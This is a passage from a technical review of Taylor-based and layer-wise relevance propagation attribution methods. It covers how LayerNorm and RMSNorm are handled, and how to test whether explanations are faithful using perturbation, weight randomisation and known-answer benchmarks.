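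This is a good argument against using the exact gradient to divide up an output, but it doesn't show that suppression is unimportant or that an explanation must omit it to conserve the output. For $(3, 4)$ with a zero baseline, the Shapley values are 1.131 for $x_1$ and −0.283 for $x_2$. They sum to the output, 0.849, and the negative value shows that $x_2$ lowered it. Computing Shapley values for thousands of activations is impractical, but a user who suspects suppression can set a few large activations to zero and rerun the model.

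### Ablations of the normalisation rule

Comparing whole methods often reveals little about normalisation, because the methods also treat attention differently. An attention head averages information from several tokens, using weights that a softmax computes from those same tokens. Ali and colleagues hold the weights constant, so relevance passes only through the information being averaged. AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the weights and that information, then applies gradient×input to the softmax. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares these two methods with a third, ALTI-Logit. All three treat normalisation as linear, so the differences between their scores don't show which normalisation rule works best.

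To isolate the effect of each change, Ali and colleagues started from gradient×input and held constant only the attention weights, only LayerNorm's divisor, or both. They scored the explanations with the activation and pruning tasks that Schnake and colleagues had used for graph networks. Higher scores are better for activation and lower scores for pruning.

| Data | Score | Neither | Attention only | LayerNorm only | Both |
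|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Activation | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Pruning | 2.10 | 2.02 | 1.78 | 1.56 |
| Hate speech in tweets | Activation | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| Hate speech in tweets | Pruning | 6.69 | 6.43 | 5.02 | 4.88 |
| Molecules (BACE) | Activation | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| Molecules (BACE) | Pruning | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.65 | 1.61 |

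Holding the divisor constant improved both scores on all nine datasets tested, with or without also holding the attention weights constant. On most datasets, it helped more than holding the attention weights constant did. The smallest gain was on handwritten digits, where the activation score rose only from 0.942 to 0.947.

Mehri and colleagues instead started with all of LibraGrad's corrections and removed some. They used EVA2-S on ImageNet photographs. The deletion score measures how much accuracy the model loses as one removes the highest-ranked parts of the image. The segmentation score measures how well the attributions match the outline of the object. Higher is better for both.

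| Corrections applied | Deletion | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.1 | 79.4 |
| All except LayerNorm | 55.3 | 72.1 |
| All except attention | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| All except LayerNorm and attention | 63.6 | 66.2 |
| None | 50.9 | 51.5 |

Mehri and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm is the most important factor. The deletion scores support this: leaving out the LayerNorm correction worsens the score by 18.8 points, three times as much as leaving out the attention correction. On segmentation, these two corrections matter about equally, and leaving out the correction for multiplied branches does slightly more harm than leaving out either (71.1).

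The effect of the LayerNorm correction also depends on the attention rule. Without the attention correction, adding the LayerNorm correction raises the deletion score by only 4.4 points, from 63.6 to 68.0. With the exact gradient through LayerNorm, correcting attention lowers the score from 63.6 to 55.3.

A further experiment supports the same conclusion, though less directly. LibraGrad also improved explanations of MLP-Mixer, an image classifier without attention layers. In this model, LibraGrad corrects only LayerNorm and the activation function, and correcting the activation function made little difference on EVA2-S.

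Both ablations compare a constant divisor with the exact gradient in LayerNorm. They are good evidence against the exact gradient for these models, which date from before 2025, but they don't compare the constant divisor with the identity rule or include a large language model with RMSNorm. Removing inputs also tests the ranking as a whole, so a method can score well even if it misses an occasional suppressing feature.

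### RMSNorm in current systems

Recent work on transformers mostly keeps the divisor fixed. Arras and colleagues extended ALTI-Logit to the Llama models by adapting it to RMSNorm, treating the divisor as a constant. They also proved that gradient×input, with a few operations modified, gives both LRP and AttnLRP. On the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, this approach ran about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software, which replaces the backward function of every layer.

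Researchers in other fields have adopted this form. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses it to find which variables in a time series influence which others. It multiplies the input by a gradient computed with modified rules for attention and normalisation, then averages the absolute values over many samples. Atad and colleagues also keep the divisor fixed in their linear map of a whole transformer.

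Some systems now use relevance to change what a model does. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) applies AttnLRP to models that answer questions about images and sound, including Qwen2.5-VL and MiniCPM-o 4.5. At each step of the answer, the method adjusts the model's internal keys and values so that the image or sound receives more relevance, while a penalty keeps the predictions close to the original ones. On a test of whether LLaVA-1.5 reports objects that aren't in the picture, the method raised average accuracy from 79.8% to 87.9%. This suggests that the relevance scores carry useful information about the model's reliance on images, but it isn't evidence for a particular normalisation rule, because the test changed the whole procedure at once.

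*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu et al., 2026) trains vision-language models to focus on the relevant part of an image, using a decomposition that requires less computation. It sums each image token's direct contributions to the score of the next word, without a backward pass, and leaves normalisation out of the main derivation. Omitting the last normalisation layer's divisor changes the scale of the contributions to a given word but not their order, because the divisor is the same for all of them. The layer's learned gains differ between features, however, so leaving them out can change the order.

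Users can check the normalisation layers in a new model by adding up one token's relevance before and after each layer. With the exact gradient, the total falls to almost zero below the layer. With RMSNorm and a detached divisor, the two totals should agree up to rounding error, so a drop to near zero usually means that the program missed a layer.

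## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Adding up the relevance can reveal a mistake in the program, but it can't show whether the right inputs received that relevance. Five tests, run in the order below, give a fuller picture:

| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the sum of the attributions with the explained output | The method accounts for nearly all of the output | A programming error, relevance left in the biases, or a large Taylor remainder |
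| 2. Remove inputs from the highest attribution down and from the lowest up, and compare both with a random order | The ranking predicts how the output responds to this kind of removal | The ranking is uninformative, or the removal does not match the explanation's reference point |
| 3. Explain a different class | The attributions depend on the output one explains | The attributions show what the network responds to, not why it preferred one class |
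| 4. Replace the trained weights with random ones | The attributions depend on what the network learned | The attributions may mostly reflect the input or the architecture |
| 5. Explain a task with known relevant inputs | The method finds those inputs for this model and task | The method misses them, or the model relies on something else |

### Why conservation is weak evidence

The conservation error is the part of the output that the attributions miss, relative to the amount they should explain:

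$$\frac{\bigl|\, f(x) - f(\tilde x) - \sum_i R_i \,\bigr|}{\bigl|\, f(x) - f(\tilde x) \,\bigr|} .$$

For a plain Taylor expansion, the numerator is the size of the remainder, so the error measures how well the retained terms approximate the function. The error is much less informative for layer-wise relevance propagation, because most of its rules pass on all the relevance they receive, whatever the network computes. Sarpong and Commey note that methods designed to conserve the output pass this check trivially.

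The check is still useful for finding bugs. Biases can absorb relevance in LRP, so Arras and colleagues suggest setting them all to zero and then looking for a discrepancy.

Rescaling an explanation can also make it conserve the output. For example, the function $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ outputs 12 at $(5, 4, 3)$, and the inputs contribute 5, 4 and 3 when measured from zero. Arbitrary relevances of 1, 1 and 4 sum to 6, so doubling them to 2, 2 and 8 makes them sum to 12. The conservation error is then zero, but two thirds of the output goes to $x_3$, which contributed the least. Some LRP-based methods for transformers restore conservation by normalising the relevances afterwards, and Arras and colleagues left these methods out of their comparison.

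A method can also violate conservation and still rank the inputs well. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes a direction representing the predicted word and propagates it backwards through a language model. The method handles the softmax in the attention layers with a Taylor approximation, which breaks conservation but gives more stable gradients. It got the best total score on all three datasets in the paper's perturbation test.

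### Removing inputs in both directions

Removing the highest-ranked inputs first mainly tests the top of the ranking. Removing the lowest-ranked first tests whether the inputs with little attribution are unimportant. If the explanation is good, the output falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so the difference between the areas under the two curves summarises both tests.

Lee and Millan Arias ran both versions on the image classifier VGG-16, replacing 1,024 pixels at a time with values from a blurred copy of the image. The table gives the area lost compared with the output for the unaltered image. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

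| Method | Area lost, highest first (higher is better) | Area lost, lowest first (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicLRP | 2.65 | 0.88 | 1.77 |
| LRP from the Zennit library | 2.72 | 1.02 | 1.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.87 | 1.37 | 1.50 |
| Gradient | 2.58 | 1.85 | 0.73 |
| Random order | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.00 |

SmoothGrad did best when the highest-ranked pixels were blurred first, while DynamicLRP did best when the lowest-ranked pixels were blurred first and also did best overall. A researcher who tested only one direction could have reported either method as the best. Most of the loss in the first column would have happened anyway, since blurring pixels in random order already produces a loss of 2.40. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the same comparison gave differences of 0.10 for integrated gradients and −0.02 for a random order, so integrated gradients was barely informative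 on that model.

The infidelity score, another metric that Sarpong and Commey discuss, tests the sizes of the attributions as well as their ranking. It is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change. Setting each input to zero in turn lowers the output by 5, 4 and 3, but the rescaled attributions predict drops of 2, 2 and 8. The squared errors are 9, 4 and 25, which average 12.7. The attributions 5, 4 and 3 have an infidelity of zero.

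### The replacement value as a reference point

"Removing" an input means replacing it with some other value, which acts as a second reference point. The choice of that value can determine which explanation scores best.

Suppose two people explain the output of 12 in the example above. Explanation A expands at zero and gives 5, 4 and 3. Explanation B expands at the average input, $(4, 2, 0)$, where the output is 6, and gives 1, 2 and 3. Both are exact first-order Taylor expansions of a linear function. A explains the rise from 0 to 12, B explains the rise from 6 to 12, and they rank the inputs in opposite orders. Removing the highest-ranked inputs first gives:

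| Replacement value | Explanation | Order of removal | Output after each step | Area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 12, 7, 3, 0 | 5.33 |
| Zero | B | $x_3, x_2, x_1$ | 12, 9, 5, 0 | 6.67 |
| Zero | Random (average) | – | 12, 8, 4, 0 | 6.00 |
| Average input | A | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 12, 11, 9, 6 | 9.67 |
| Average input | B | $x_3, x_2, x_1$ | 12, 9, 7, 6 | 8.33 |
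| Average input | Random (average) | – | 12, 10, 8, 6 | 9.00 |

A scores better when removed inputs are replaced with zeros, and B scores better when they are replaced with averages. In each case, the other ranking scores worse than a random order, although nothing is wrong with it. Removing the lowest-ranked inputs first doesn't help, because it only swaps the two curves.

A test of whether an explanation describes the change it claims to describe should use the explanation's own reference point as the replacement value. A comparison of methods with different reference points should include several replacement values, because a single value may favour the method that uses it as its reference point. For example, Jantsch and colleagues remove tokens by setting their embeddings to zero. Their method multiplies each embedding by a vector, so it also measures contributions relative to zero. Other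 replacement values might give a different gap between the methods, though this doesn't invalidate their result.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph with black squares or a sentence with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output can fall because the input is strange rather than because it has lost an important part. Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network on data with the highest-ranked inputs removed, and comparing the loss of accuracy with that from random removal. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, but each measurement requires training a new network. The new network may also use inputs that the original ignored, so the test reveals more about the information in the data than about the original network's output.

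Another solution is to train the model on altered inputs from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this part of its definition of faithfulness. The attributions must predict the effects of a given set of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have included those interventions. If the test masks words, for instance, the model must have been trained on masked text. Most Taylor explanations concern existing models that don't meet this condition.

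*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that perturbation tests are unreliable for language models. A model may answer a question from what it learned in training, so masking the relevant sentence doesn't change the answer. The explanation could then be wrong about the sentence's relevance, or the model could have had two sources that were each sufficient for the answer. Perturbation can also produce unnatural text that triggers unrelated behaviour, such as a refusal to answer.

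The intermediate steps matter too. In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) gradually revealed pairs of pictures that differed in one factor, such as the background, and recorded the difference between a classifier's two outputs at each step. Changing only how the pictures were revealed increased the total response by nearly 80%, but the part that agreed with the final difference hardly changed. For pairs whose final outputs were almost the same, the response at the intermediate steps more than quadrupled. This suggests that partly altered pictures can produce large responses that have little to do with the factor's effect in the complete picture.

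Tomsett and colleagues, whose work Sarpong and Commey review, found that several popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, and that the method ranked first by one was often ranked last by another. Agreement between two different metrics is therefore more convincing than a large lead on one.

### Changing the explained class

For this test, it helps to explain the difference between two class scores as well as each score separately. If an input adds 5 to both the "cat" and "dog" scores, it is strong evidence for both classes but doesn't favour either, so its attribution for the difference should be zero. One can then repeat the perturbation test, ranking the inputs by these attributions and recording the difference between the scores. If the difference falls no faster than with a random order, the explanation doesn't show why the model scored "cat" above "dog", even if the heatmap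 covers the cat.

### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the heatmaps of trained networks with those of networks with random weights. The layers were randomised either cumulatively, from the output down to the input, or one at a time with the rest left unchanged. If a heatmap stays the same after randomisation, it can't help anyone find a fault in what the network learned.

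They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. An explanation that looks the same for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels does not depend on the relationship between images and labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed these tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues compared such heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which highlights similar outlines without using a network or training data.

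Gradient×input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. On Inception v3, an image classifier, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised. The rank correlation between the absolute attributions before and after randomisation also stayed high. But with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Randomising a model's weights can leave the ranking of its attributions unchanged. Take the inputs $(0, 2, 1)$ and a linear model with the trained weights $(5, 3, -1)$. Gradient×input gives 0, 6 and −1. With the random weights $(-4, -2, 1)$, it gives 0, −4 and 1. The ranking by absolute size is the same, partly because an input of zero gets zero attribution whatever its weight. The ranking by signed value is reversed, so a test that randomises the weights should use signed attributions. Other Taylor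 attributions also contain the displacement from the root point, so a heatmap may resemble the object in a picture because of the picture itself.

### The reply to weight randomisation

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) objected to ranking methods by how much their explanations change when a network's weights are randomised. Several of them had helped develop LRP, which had scored poorly in such rankings. They tested three image classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, blurring the regions each method ranked highest. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking by weight randomisation.

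Part of their explanation is that randomisation tests reward noise. The structural similarity score, which researchers often use to compare the heatmaps, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C} ,$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the heatmaps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. With variances of 1 and $C = 0.01$, two heatmaps with a covariance of 0.5 get a factor of 0.50, while two heatmaps of unrelated noise get 0.005. Since the test treats low similarity as good, a method that returned random numbers would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps gradient-based methods in this test.

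The rest of their explanation is that randomising layers from the top leaves parts of the network's computation intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake in a photograph, no change to the upper layers can make the output depend on it, so a faithful heatmap must leave the patch blank both before and after randomisation. Skip connections also carry information past a randomised layer. In a ResNet-34, randomising one layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, and the LRP heatmap also barely changed, as it should.

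Strongly active neurons also tend to remain important when the weights are randomised. Binder and colleagues consider two groups of neurons that feed the same neuron through random weights. They prove that if the groups are the same size and one has activations at least ten times as large, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution. The same regions of the image can therefore dominate the heatmap even though randomising the weights has changed the output.

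Other researchers found that the outcome depends on the setup. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images constructed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation then passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer one over the other. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the results also depend on how one randomises the weights.

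Binder and colleagues accept the original premise that changing the weights should change the model's behaviour and thus the explanation. They keep the test as a yes-or-no check for any effect of randomisation, and reject it only as a way to rank methods that pass. This compromise is sensible because a partly unchanged heatmap is not a failure if the output is also partly unchanged, so one should record both. But a method still fails if its heatmaps stay the same when the output has changed completely. The $z^+$ rule comes close to failing in this way in deep networks, because its propagation matrices converge towards rank one.

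A pass also applies only to the rule tested. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as passing, but the evidence they cite is for LRP-ε, which is nearly the same as gradient×input in ReLU networks.

Binder and colleagues also point out that randomisation turns a trained model into an implausible one, while perturbation turns a realistic input into an implausible one. They prefer perturbation because it at least tests explanations of the trained model, although they agree that its results depend on how one alters the input.

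### A language task with known answers

When a task's relevant inputs are known, an explanation can be tested without altering the model or the input. Arras and colleagues used subject–verb agreement. A language model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and a good explanation should identify the verb's subject. They took about 29,000 examples from natural text, located the subjects with an automatic parser, and explained the difference between the scores of the two verb forms.

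They compared LRP with constant attention weights, AttnLRP, and ALTI-Logit, which traces contributions forward through the layers. They also included gradient×input and the size of the gradient. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank. An example scores 1 if a word from the subject has the highest attribution, $\frac{1}{2}$ if the best-placed one comes second, and so on:

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
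|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient size | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient×input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on the Llama models and ALTI-Logit on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the models have similar components. Someone choosing a method for a new language model therefore can't rely on how well it worked on another family. Unmodified gradient×input did badly everywhere, probably because of the normalisation layers, and was slightly worse than random on the small GPT-2.

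Which method does best also depends on the score. LRP narrowly beat ALTI-Logit on both GPT-2 models (0.367 against 0.342, and 0.407 against 0.402) when scored by the share of positive relevance that falls on the subject. All three decomposition methods did worse than random on another score, where a token is correct if its relevance is positive inside the subject, or zero or negative outside it. Arras and colleagues concluded that this score was flawed, because tokens outside the subject can legitimately have positive relevance. In "these old keys", for example, "these" also supports a plural verb.

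The same example shows the main limitation of known answers. The parser identifies the word that should determine the verb, but a model may have relied on a different one. Errors in the answers also affect the scores. An earlier benchmark treated the first subject in each sentence as correct, even if it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small with those answers and 0.81 with the corrected ones.

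Bastings and colleagues' protocol, which Sarpong and Commey also describe, addresses the problem by adding an artificial clue to the training data, such as a word that always appears with one label. Researchers first confirm that the trained model uses the clue, then check whether the explanation ranks it near the top. This check should accompany the change of class because, as the CLEVR-XAI benchmark shows, a heatmap can highlight the right object without depending on the model's answer.

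### Comparisons by a method's own developers

Many of these results come from researchers testing their own methods. ALTI-Logit, LRP for transformers and AttnLRP each gave the best results in the paper that introduced or extended it, but none was best on every model when Arras and colleagues compared all three. Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek worked on both that comparison and AttnLRP. However, another method beat AttnLRP on GPT-2, which makes it less likely that they tuned the benchmark in AttnLRP's favour.

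Jantsch and colleagues tested their method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured how much probability the correct next token kept when they removed the highest-ranked tokens, and how much it kept when only those tokens remained. The total score is the second area minus the first, so higher is better:

| Method | Factual sentences | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
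| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Gradient×input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

The new method led by a wide margin on two datasets, but on reading comprehension it was only slightly better than averaging the attention weights. DePass, another decomposition method, was far better than random on reading comprehension but far worse than random on film reviews, so testing it on only one of these datasets would have been misleading. The comparison doesn't show an improvement over the closest alternative, because it includes neither LRP nor AttnLRP. The new method uses AttnLRP's Taylor approximation of the softmax.

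Lee and Millan Arias also tested DynamicLRP on two models that answer questions from a passage of text. The token with the highest attribution fell inside the model's own answer 97.5% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. They ran no other method on this task and took AttnLRP's figures from an earlier paper, which measured overlap with the answer differently. The high percentages show that DynamicLRP locates the answer, but not whether it finds the words in the question that led the model to that answer.

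*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* uses its perturbation test both to compare methods and to choose the best combination of LRP rules for each model, which can also give LRP an advantage over methods with no settings to tune. However, the test ranks the genes using separate sets of cells, so a good score is less likely to reflect peculiarities of the cells in the test.

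### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies in general. For a Taylor-based explanation, a reader needs at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Expansion point | The point or the method for finding it, whether each neuron has its own, and whether displacements start from the same point |
| Order | The highest order retained and the rule for dividing interaction terms |
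| Rule for each layer | The name and parameters of each rule, and the treatment of biases |
| Normalisation | Whether the layers are merged, have a constant scale, follow the identity rule or use the exact gradient; for LayerNorm, also the treatment of the mean |
| Unexplained remainder | Its size before any rescaling, with the relevance absorbed by biases listed separately |
| Replacement value | The value used in the perturbation test, the number of inputs removed at each step, and the result for a random order |

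The report should also name the explained output, since a class score, a probability and a difference between two scores have different explanations.

Small inconsistencies in a paper can make a test impossible to repeat. Lee and Millan Arias give the $\gamma$ values for their vision transformer (130 for convolutions and 0.001 for linear layers) and the exact blur settings. But they pair the vision transformer with ImageNette and VGG-16 with CIFAR-10 in the text, and the other way round in the table captions.
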